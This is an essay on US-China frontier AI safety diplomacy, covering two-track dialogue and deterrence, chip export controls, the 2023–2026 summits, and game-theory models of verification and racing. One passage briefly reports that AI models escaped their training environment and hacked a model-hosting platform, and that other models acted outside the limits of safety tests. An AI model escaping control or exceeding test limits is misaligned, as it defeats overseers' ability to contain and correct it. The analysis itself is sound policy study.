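# Dialogue and deterrence together in international talks on frontier AI safety

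## What it means to negotiate and stay on guard at once

In a two-track policy, a state negotiates with a rival to lower tension while keeping up the defences, checks and pressure it would need if the negotiation failed. (The name is unrelated to "Track 2", the diplomats' term for unofficial meetings.) Governments have followed such policies on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and the United States and China now follow one on advanced artificial intelligence.

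On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both points the next day; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Seven weeks later the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against evading American chip controls by renting the chips' computing power from data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). China's ministries objected. Four days after the rule was announced, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to the Chinese side, pledged closer cooperation on AI.

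The same officials work on both dialogue and deterrence. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In the same remarks, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Five days later, the Commerce Department credited the chip rule to Bessent's department and the National Security Council.

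### The vocabulary

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A model that led the field two years ago usually no longer counts as frontier AI. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said Xi had agreed to the term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the State Council kept writing "AI".

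*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run these systems, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if a data centre will offer companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units on the scale US export officials use for chip performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

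Most of the other terms come from the Cold War. *Détente* is a deliberate easing of tension between rivals who remain rivals. In Shenzhen the two presidents hugged and promised stable relations, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, as The Straits Times noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. *Deterrence* means keeping a rival from an act by making it expect that the act will fail or leave it worse off. China's Commerce Ministry tried this that week by threatening countermeasures before the chip rule had taken effect. It had a means of retaliating because China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

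*Readiness* is the standing ability to detect a violation, respond to it and resume one's own restricted activity. For example, a country that has agreed to stop training models above a certain size is ready if it can detect a rival's forbidden training run and still has the chips, power supply and engineers to start training again within weeks. It is no longer ready if those engineers have taken other jobs.

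*Verification* means collecting and assessing evidence that a party is keeping an agreement, for instance by comparing a data centre's electricity use with what its owner has declared. The agreement must be precise enough to check. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. An inspector could do very little with that agreement because no written statement from the talks contains it, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

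A *confidence-building measure* is a step, such as a hotline, a notification or a visit, that makes intentions clearer without limiting capabilities. The incident channel is one, and it doesn't require either government to train fewer models.

### The security dilemma

Two states can both want peace and still arm against each other. One builds up its forces because it cannot be sure of its neighbour's intentions. The neighbour, equally unsure, builds up in turn, which leaves the first state with more reason to worry than it had at the start. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. In 1978, Robert Jervis argued that it is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell from a weapon whether its owner means to attack or to defend.

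This can happen without malice on either side, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the two states.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 1 |
| State builds | 3 | 2 |

The state likes mutual restraint best, even more than getting ahead of a trusting rival, so it has no wish to attack. But it fears holding back while the rival builds. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the rival holding back, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. A state that puts *p* at 40% will build. If the rival reasons the same way, both build and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 4 each.

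Frontier AI seems to do badly on Jervis's test of telling attack from defence, because the same model can serve a bank, a laboratory and a general staff. China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions and act faster than its adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA. The hardware for such work also has many innocent uses. US officials had to exempt "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies, from the licence requirement in the November rule.

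Capability is also hard to see from outside. A satellite can photograph a data centre as easily as a missile silo, but the picture will not show which model is in training there or how good it is, and a developer can keep a finished model unreleased for months. Rented compute makes this harder still. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), explains that a customer can use chips in another company's data centre without receiving any hardware or software. A government can therefore know where the chips are without knowing who is using them.

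An early lead may also compound, because the best systems help to build their successors faster than a rival can catch up. This is uncertain, since followers can copy, often cheaply, but the possibility alone can frighten a government. Bessent called China's getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Trump, in the same month that he agreed to the incident channel, said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. In the table, a compounding lead makes it much worse to hold back alone. If the payoff for doing so falls from 1 to −5, the threshold for *p* rises from one half to seven eighths, so the state must be almost 90% sure that its rival will hold back too before restraint makes sense.

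The spiral is already visible in how each side interprets the other's actions. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) described a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the curbs Washington imposes to protect its lead give China a reason to build its own technology, which leaves Washington with less to withhold next time.

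The danger of accidents, by contrast, favors restraint. A state that expects a race to end in disaster for everyone will put a lower value on the outcome where both build, which makes restraint look better at any given level of trust, but only if one state racing alone is less dangerous than two. The two governments can discuss this danger without liking each other. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

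Verification can raise *p* if the rival really is holding back. Readiness makes the worst outcome less bad, because a state that can catch up quickly loses less if its rival cheats. If readiness raises the −5 to 1, the minimum *p* that justifies restraint falls from seven eighths to one half. On this reasoning, precautions make restraint easier to justify. NATO adopted much the same idea in 1967.

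### The Harmel Report

In 1966 France, under Charles de Gaulle, pulled out of NATO's integrated military structure, which puts allied forces under a common command. It stayed in the alliance, but the withdrawal was a considerable shock. The founding treaty of 1949 let members leave after twenty years, and according to DVIDS (2017), the US military's media service, there were fears that NATO would cease to exist.

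The French decision reflected a question about what the alliance was for if the Soviet threat was easing. The Atlantic Council notes that allied governments had held different views on détente since Stalin's death, and Macintyre adds in *Britain, Germany and the Harmel report* that the public in NATO countries had begun to doubt the organisation's usefulness. *Détente versus Alliance* (2008), a history of the episode, treats it as fundamentally a crisis of legitimacy. For West Germany, an important ally, détente was itself a danger. According to the Berlin Policy Journal, Bonn feared that its partners might make peace with the East on the basis of a divided Germany.

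In 1966, Pierre Harmel, the Belgian foreign minister, proposed that NATO's fifteen members study the alliance's future tasks. In December 1967 they adopted *The Future Tasks of the Alliance*, now known as the Harmel Report. The allies gave NATO two functions. The first was to stay strong and united enough to deter attack and lesser coercion, and to defend members' territory if deterrence failed. The second was to seek a more stable relationship with the East in which the two sides could resolve the underlying political disputes.

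With the German question open, the allies could not rule out a crisis, and conditions were too unstable for balanced cuts in forces. They would therefore keep enough military capability to assure the balance, which would create a climate of stability, security and confidence in which negotiation could make progress. For this reason they called military security and détente "not contradictory but complementary". They also called collective defence the necessary condition for effective policies to relax tensions. This goes further than saying that the two can coexist, because it implies that a state that disarms first in the hope of better relations removes what would have made them possible.

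They also set limits. They saw the relaxation of tensions as part of a long process towards a European settlement, not as the final goal. Each ally should work to improve its own relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, but the pursuit of détente "must not be allowed to split the Alliance". On arms control, they promised only to study measures, including balanced force reductions, and to prepare for a time when talks might be fruitful. Dialogue was limited at the start, much as an incident channel is limited today.

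The Harmel Report proves little on its own. The allies asserted that strength makes a relaxation of tensions possible, but did not show it. They called their own forces a stabilising factor in world politics without asking how those forces looked from Moscow, which is where the security dilemma begins. They were also writing for one another. Governments that wanted détente and governments that feared it needed a text they could all accept, and "complementary" was a convenient word for that purpose. The formula worked well enough as alliance management that NATO still describes it, with approval, as a dual-track policy of deterrence and détente. Its central claim, however, is a hypothesis about how rivals behave, and has to be tested against the record of later negotiations. The allies also assumed a military balance that each side could at least roughly see. Intelligence services could estimate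 the number of tank divisions in East Germany, but nobody has a comparable count of AI capability.

### Appeasement, containment and "trust, but verify"

Critics of any talks with a rival tend to call them appeasement. The standard case is Munich in 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, hoping this would satisfy him. Britain was rearming at the time, so a government can build up its weapons and still appease. Appeasement means conceding to a demand without getting anything of substance in return or having a plan to take the concession back. By this definition, Washington would be appeasing Beijing if it dropped its chip rule simply because Beijing disliked it, but not if it traded part of the rule for inspections of data centres and kept the power to restore it.

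A government that pursues pure containment does the opposite, staying on guard but giving up talks. It tries to keep the rival from advancing until the rival changes or weakens from within. Applied to AI, this would mean chip controls and secrecy with no dialogue. The government would avoid the risk of conceding too much, but both governments would be left guessing if an accident in one country looked like an attack to the other.

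"Trust, but verify" is closer, and people often use it as if it meant the same thing. Ronald Reagan took the phrase from a Russian proverb and repeated it to Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1987, when they signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. The phrase is advice about checking that the other side keeps an existing agreement. A two-track policy also has to work before there is any agreement to check, which is largely the situation with AI now, and after a check has found cheating, when somebody must decide how to respond. Verification is only one part of staying on guard, because a government that detected all cheating would still lose if it could neither respond nor catch up.

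Three questions about how to run such a policy remain open. The first is what each track consists of. Talks can stop at setting up a telephone line or go as far as limits on training, and staying on guard can mean inspecting data centres, withholding chips or threatening to disable a rival's project. The second is how each track affects the other. Defence supports détente on the Harmel reasoning, but by the logic of the security dilemma it may wreck it. The third is what keeps both tracks going, which in the autumn of 2026 seemed to depend heavily on Trump and Xi. WilmerHale read the unusual credit to the Treasury and the National Security Council as a sign that US agencies were split over whether to issue the chip rule at all. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and the trade truce under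 which they met expires on 10 January 2027.

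## What governments have agreed, and what they have tightened, since 2023

The United States was already combining talks with restrictions on China before the rapport between Trump and Xi. On 17 October 2023 the Biden administration widened its controls on selling AI chips to China. Fifteen days later a Chinese vice-minister joined American, British and other officials at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety, and China signed the summit's declaration. Two weeks later, Joe Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI.

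Much the same happened over the next three years. The table pairs each act of dialogue with the tightening closest to it in time.

| Dialogue | Nearest tightening |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, 1–2 November 2023 | US widens chip controls, 17 October 2023 |
| Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks, 15 November 2023 | The same controls |
| US-China talks in Geneva, 14 May 2024 | US announces higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors, 14 May 2024 |
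| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 16 November 2024 | US restricts advanced memory chips, 2 December 2024; China bans exports of three metals to the US a day later |
| Beijing summit, 13–15 May 2026 | Both sides were loosening controls, though US limits on the best chips stayed |
| Washington summit, 23–25 September 2026 | US chip rule, announced seven weeks later |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | The same rule takes effect that day |

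The closeness of the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because US agencies revised their export controls so often in this period that almost any meeting would have fallen close to a revision. There is little sign that officials timed a restriction to wreck a meeting. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump's Commerce Department announced the chip rule, and Trump told reporters that you don't want to "insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

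Neither the United States nor China has publicly cancelled AI talks because of a chip restriction. China broke off separate talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, but it gave American arms sales to Taiwan as the reason.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Geneva talks lasted one day. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI at the talks, and the Chinese said they had objected sternly there to American restrictions on their AI industry. A week earlier, Biden's Commerce Department had revoked licences to sell chips to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and on the day of the talks Biden announced that the tariff on Chinese semiconductors would rise from 25% to 50%.

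The two governments held no second round of talks, but they supported each other's non-binding resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly that year. The American resolution, in March, was on safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one, in July, was on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States had already committed itself to the principle in its 2022 nuclear strategy, so the statement required nothing new of Washington, but it gave Washington a public commitment from China. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a government could comply with it fully even if an AI system gave its leaders a false warning of incoming missiles.

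Sixteen days later the United States restricted sales of the advanced memory that AI chips need and added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist. China responded the next day by banning sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

For the next eighteen months the American and Chinese governments had hardly any dialogue on AI. In 2025 they fought over tariffs, chips and rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics), then called a truce. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal, China promised to "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and to stop retaliating against American chip companies. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes only a suspension of the controls until November 2026. The difference matters because China could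 readily reinstate controls it had only suspended.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first trip to China by a US president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and its title highlights deals for workers, farmers and industry. The news about AI came separately. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to start talks between their governments, and that Guo, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed it. The newspaper added that little further cooperation had followed the 2024 nuclear statement before this agreement. One motive was a shared worry that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI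 governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

This time, the changes to export controls closest to the summit mostly loosened them. DigiChina notes that the United States had eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while keeping strict limits on the best chips and the machines that make them. The summit also created a Board of Trade for bargaining over "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* highlights this wording because it keeps advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls out of the bargaining. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more positive, crediting the summit with moving AI into more practical strategic dialogue.

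Both readings can be right, because the two governments had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI but had not set up a forum where they could trade chip controls for safety commitments.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Four months passed before the dialogue started, and events during the summer made it more urgent. In July a swarm of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of safety tests. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists these incidents but advises low expectations for the September summit, because earlier US-China engagement had "yielded little other than frustration".

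On 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade talks, in New York. Xinhua's report, which China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade and mentions AI only in one sentence at the end. Four days later, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI.

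That count leaves out the Geneva talks, which diplomats and security officials conducted. In 2026, tariff negotiators ran the AI dialogue. This gave it two powerful sponsors who meet often, which the Geneva talks never had. It also tied the dialogue to the trade relationship, so the dialogue may lose its organisers if the trade talks collapse.

Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that touch on national security. On 21 September he said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November, and that the aims included an emergency hotline and a shared understanding of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control (Sing Tao Daily, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制*, 2026).

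Trump took a different position in public. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, while Xi was in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him. A few hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg concludes that the administration's public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy. Another reading is that Trump objected to rules for American companies but not to a telephone line.

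The next table compares the two governments' accounts of the summit. The American wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, and the Chinese from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
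| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed "to establish" one for "SI incidents" | Agree "to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts are similar enough to suggest that officials worked from a common draft. In the American version the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese version the two sides have agreed to create it. The versions also use different prepositions before the date, so a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

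The choice between "super intelligence" ("SI") and "AI" is probably less serious than it looks, because an order Trump signed on 29 September simply replaces one term with the other, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The choice would matter more if "super intelligence" meant only the very strongest systems, since the American text would then not cover an accident with an ordinary model. Trump also claimed that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", which Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* treats as neither confirming nor denying Trump's account.

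China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further than either text, saying the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The American clause on the dialogue contains no promise to prevent anything. The Chinese description of the relationship also has the word "respect", which was missing from the American formula in May. Wang said this includes respect for each side's "core interests and major concerns". China could well argue that chip controls violate that principle.

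Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Lack of time may explain the gap. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side who said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November.

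The commentary suggests what those specifics might be. The two sides would first agree on how to classify and grade risks, since they cannot coordinate on "major risks" if they define them differently. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if it doesn't. The commentary also argues for including China fully in discussions of AI and hearing from more countries. These proposals are much more demanding than anything in the September texts, but they are one side's account of a possible agenda, and no American official has publicly endorsed them.

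At the same summit, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", Xinhua reported. The memorandum isn't specific to AI, but it could matter in an AI accident, because soldiers would probably be the first to notice an intrusion into a military network.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on 19 November, talking for about an hour on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Expectations of progress on AI had risen beforehand. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue and help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The news agency AFP expected the leaders to bring the September hotline closer to completion.

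According to the Chinese government, Xi and Trump agreed to draw up an action plan for their "relationship of strategic stability". Its account does not mention AI chips, and the White House had not yet published its own account when HeadTopics reported on the meeting.

A day later Bessent gave CNBC his account of the understanding on military decisions, which he called one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He put it in three ways, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes:

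- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different rules. The first would require a person to take part whenever an AI system chose a target or moved a patrol boat. The second covers only major actions, and Bessent did not say what makes an action major. The third covers only the launch, so a commander could start an operation and then leave the software to run it. A state that wanted freedom to use autonomous drones could accept the third and reject the first.

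All three versions give the human a weak role, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in two minutes, without the time or information to question any of them, is involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define clearly which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that people still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, which makes it hard to know where the limits should go.

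The Chinese account differs on almost every point. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* adds that Xi also called for stronger communication and coordination.

Bessent described an agreement between the two leaders, while Xinhua reported what Xi said the two countries should do and did not record Trump's answer. Bessent spoke of military decisions, but Xi's sentence did not mention the armed forces. Xi's word "control" is stronger than Bessent's "involved", but he applied it to AI in general, where it amounts to an aspiration, and his sentence does not specify what China's military may no longer do.

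The two accounts don't contradict each other, since human control of AI in general would include military AI. The leaders may have discussed weapons and reached a real understanding that China preferred to leave out of its published account. Or Xi may have made his usual remark about human control, which he had also made in Washington, and Bessent may have made it sound like more of an agreement than it was. Only the people in the room know what was agreed. The broader 2026 commitment is less well documented than the narrow one that both governments wrote down in Lima in 2024, because the evidence for it is one official's remarks on television, which he gave in three versions.

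Bessent also insisted that the understanding would not affect the race. He told CNBC that American developers must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that Washington would have the "proper chip restrictions" in place. In his speech at the same summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good". Xi was meanwhile calling for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

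### Whether the November round took place

Reports from November often treat the leaders' meeting and the next round of the AI dialogue as the same event. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which carries the AFP preview, describes "AI safety talks between Trump and Xi" at the Shenzhen summit. If the two were the same event, the November exchange promised in September took place on the 19th.

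Two Chinese-language reports point to a separate session. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese newspaper group, reported that the two sides had confirmed a round for 27 November. Officials were preparing it through the trade consultation mechanism and had met online and in person to settle the agenda and participants. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month, so Caixin evidently did not count the Shenzhen meeting as the dialogue.

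So the officials planned their own session for 27 November, eight days after the summit. We have no confirmation that it took place. Whether it did matters more than most of what the leaders said in Shenzhen, because the September texts left nearly every practical question about the incident channel to that session.

### The wider forums

Most other governments have a stake in these talks but do not take part in them. Their main forum has been a series of AI summits. China and the United States both signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, companies made their own safety pledges, and China's government did not join the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed but the United States and Britain refused. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United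 States and China, endorsed the declaration. Its commitments were voluntary and its emphasis had moved from catastrophe to spreading the benefits of AI, which made it easier for both powers to sign.

The United Nations moved more slowly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can set rules. Even so, the United States voted in February 2026 against appointing the panel's members.

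In July 2026 China launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg. China presents it to the developing world as a way to share AI, in contrast to a market that a few American companies dominate. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member, warned that steps taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The warning was aimed at American chip controls, and it explains why many governments would be wary of a safety agreement written by the two leaders in AI. A country without frontier developers may see a limit on the spread of dangerous models as much like a limit on its own access.

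At the same session Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global system of alerts. The United States and China have instead begun with the alerts, the third step in his proposal.

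### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a "pact" on AI safety. He takes over from Trump at the Miami summit in December 2026 and hopes to conclude the pact at a leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico analysis, compares this to Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to tighten financial regulation after the 2008 crash.

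Burnham gave MPs four principles for the pact: humans should control AI, laboratories should be open about new discoveries, outsiders should verify how developers manage risk, and governments should maximise the technology's benefits. The third is the most ambitious because it would require independent checks. But those checks would apply to companies, so a government could accept them without letting foreign inspectors near its military projects.

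British officials plan to start modestly, by pressing the principles in private in Miami, where they expect no separate session on AI and where the war in Ukraine will dominate. Some of them have two stages in mind. The first would be technical standards, many already under discussion, that companies could largely police themselves. The second would be a formal global agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

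The timetable is awkward because Burnham himself told MPs at a hearing that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. He and his staff worked on the principles over the weekend before the hearing. One MP from his own party complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. The plan's one advantage is that China and the United States both belong to the G20, and Burnham will control its agenda for a year.

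### Commitments to talk, notify, refrain and accept checks

The results of three years look different when sorted by what each commitment requires a government to do. The next table covers only what the United States and China have agreed with each other.

| Commitment | What the two governments have agreed | Condition in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To talk | A regular AI dialogue | One exchange held in September 2026; the November round unconfirmed |
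| To notify | A channel for AI incidents; a planned military memorandum on crises | Agreed in principle, without a public definition of an incident |
| To refrain | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024); human involvement in major military operations (2026) | The first in writing from both sides; the second only in Bessent's account |
| To accept checks | Nothing | Empty |

Both entries in the third row concern what armed forces may do with AI, so the row has no entries on frontier AI itself. Neither government has agreed to refrain from training a model of any size, releasing one that fails a safety test, or using AI to break into the other's networks.

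Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but that Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him more room to approve discussions. On that view, the talks are possible partly because they require few concessions.

A company that ships a controlled chip without a licence breaks American law, and officials can fine it or prosecute its managers. A government faces no comparable penalty for skipping a round of the dialogue or not reporting an accident. The closest proposal is Yuyuan Tantian's suggestion that the two countries decide in advance how to deal with a failure to report. They would first need a way to detect unreported incidents.

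## Why concessions and precautions can undermine each other

Suppose the United States and China agree to report serious AI accidents to each other, and one conceals an accident. It may have been cheating, in which case a threat of penalties might deter it from doing so again. Or it may have feared that the other government would use the news to justify new chip controls. In that case, a threat would confirm its fear and lead it to hide the next accident more carefully.

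### The deterrence model and the spiral model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis described two ways governments blunder into war. In the deterrence model, a state wants to expand, and it attacks because others look too weak or too timid to resist. Firmness would stop it, while concessions encourage it to ask for more. In the spiral model, the state mainly wants to be safe. It takes its rival's threats and new weapons as signs of a coming attack and arms in response, so firmness makes both sides more afraid.

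Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, later matched each model with a war. On the usual reading, threats and insecurity led to war in 1914, though he warns that historians fiercely dispute this. War came in 1939 even though Britain had tried conciliation and taken full account of Germany's supposed security needs.

| | Rival wants to expand | Rival is mainly afraid |
|---|---|---|
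| Firmness | Rival holds back | Rival arms in reply and fear grows |
| Concessions | Rival asks for more | Rival relaxes and may reciprocate |

According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, sometimes either approach works and sometimes neither does, but often one works while the other makes things worse. A government has to choose an approach without knowing which situation it is in. Yoder and Haynes (2020) note in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that experts disagreed widely about China's intentions while Trump's first administration was highly confident that China was hostile.

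Correctly diagnosing a spiral may not be enough to stop it. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and he distinguishes three types with different causes and cures. In the type that grows out of the security dilemma, a state knows that its precautions threaten others and takes them anyway, so explaining to its government that it is frightening its neighbour would do little good.

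The debate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work, involves the same disagreement over motives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but first present the case for it as a set of payoffs. Each country gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. Under these payoffs, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so reassurance is useless, whereas it could stop a race driven only by fear. They add that racing makes the rival more likely to race, which a government would miss if it treated the rival's choice as fixed.

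A two-track policy hedges between the models by keeping enough strength to stop an aggressor while offering enough restraint for a frightened rival to reciprocate. Jervis argues that this works only if threats and promises are both conditional, so the state must show that it will do what its rival dislikes only if the rival crosses a line, and that it will do so then. If Washington kept a chip control in force, or offered to lift it, regardless of what China did, the control would give China no incentive to behave well.

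Jervis thinks firmness and reassurance are compatible in theory but often contradict each other in practice. During the Cold War, the United States had to decide whether it wanted Soviet nuclear missiles to be easy to destroy. If they were, American threats to defend Western Europe would be more believable, because the United States could hope to limit the damage to itself. But the same vulnerability would give Moscow a reason to fire the missiles in a crisis, before it lost them.

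The hedge is also less useful against a very aggressive rival. Some shared interests survive even then. Jervis gives the example of poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War refrained from using on each other. But he accepts that in many areas good military policy against such a state would be bad arms control. For AI, this suggests that Washington and Beijing could keep warning each other about accidents even if they were deeply hostile, but probably could not maintain limits on training.

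### When a state will keep its word

Now suppose the two states have an agreement that limits training. Let *g* be what a state gains by cheating undetected, *c* what it loses if the other side catches it, and *q* the chance of detection. Cheating is then worth (1 − *q*)*g* − *qc* on average. If compliance is worth zero, the state complies when *qc* is greater than (1 − *q*)*g*, which rearranges to:

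*q* > *g*/(*g* + *c*)

With the invented values *g* = 6 and *c* = 4, the threshold is 0.60, so inspectors must catch more than six violations in ten. If *c* rises to 8, the threshold falls to 0.43. Readiness is one way to raise *c*, because a government that can restart its own training within weeks and restore the penalties it had lifted can leave a cheater worse off. Readiness may also lower *g*, because a secret lead is worth less against a rival that can catch up quickly. If *g* falls to 3 while *c* stays at 8, the threshold falls to 0.27.

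Inspections are intrusive, and a government that would never accept enough inspectors to find 60% of violations might accept enough to find 30%. Precautions therefore make an agreement easier to reach to the extent that they reduce the number of inspectors it needs.

In the formula, *c* is the loss that a state considering cheating expects to suffer, so a penalty it doesn't believe in adds nothing to *c*. If *c* is zero, as it may be for a government that hides an AI incident, the threshold is 1, and a state would have nothing to lose by trying to cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

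The formula also leaves out how readiness looks to the other side. If the United States stopped training its largest models but kept a reserve data centre ready for use, American officials would call it insurance, but Chinese officials would see that the United States could use it to start a forbidden training run the day after China stopped its own.

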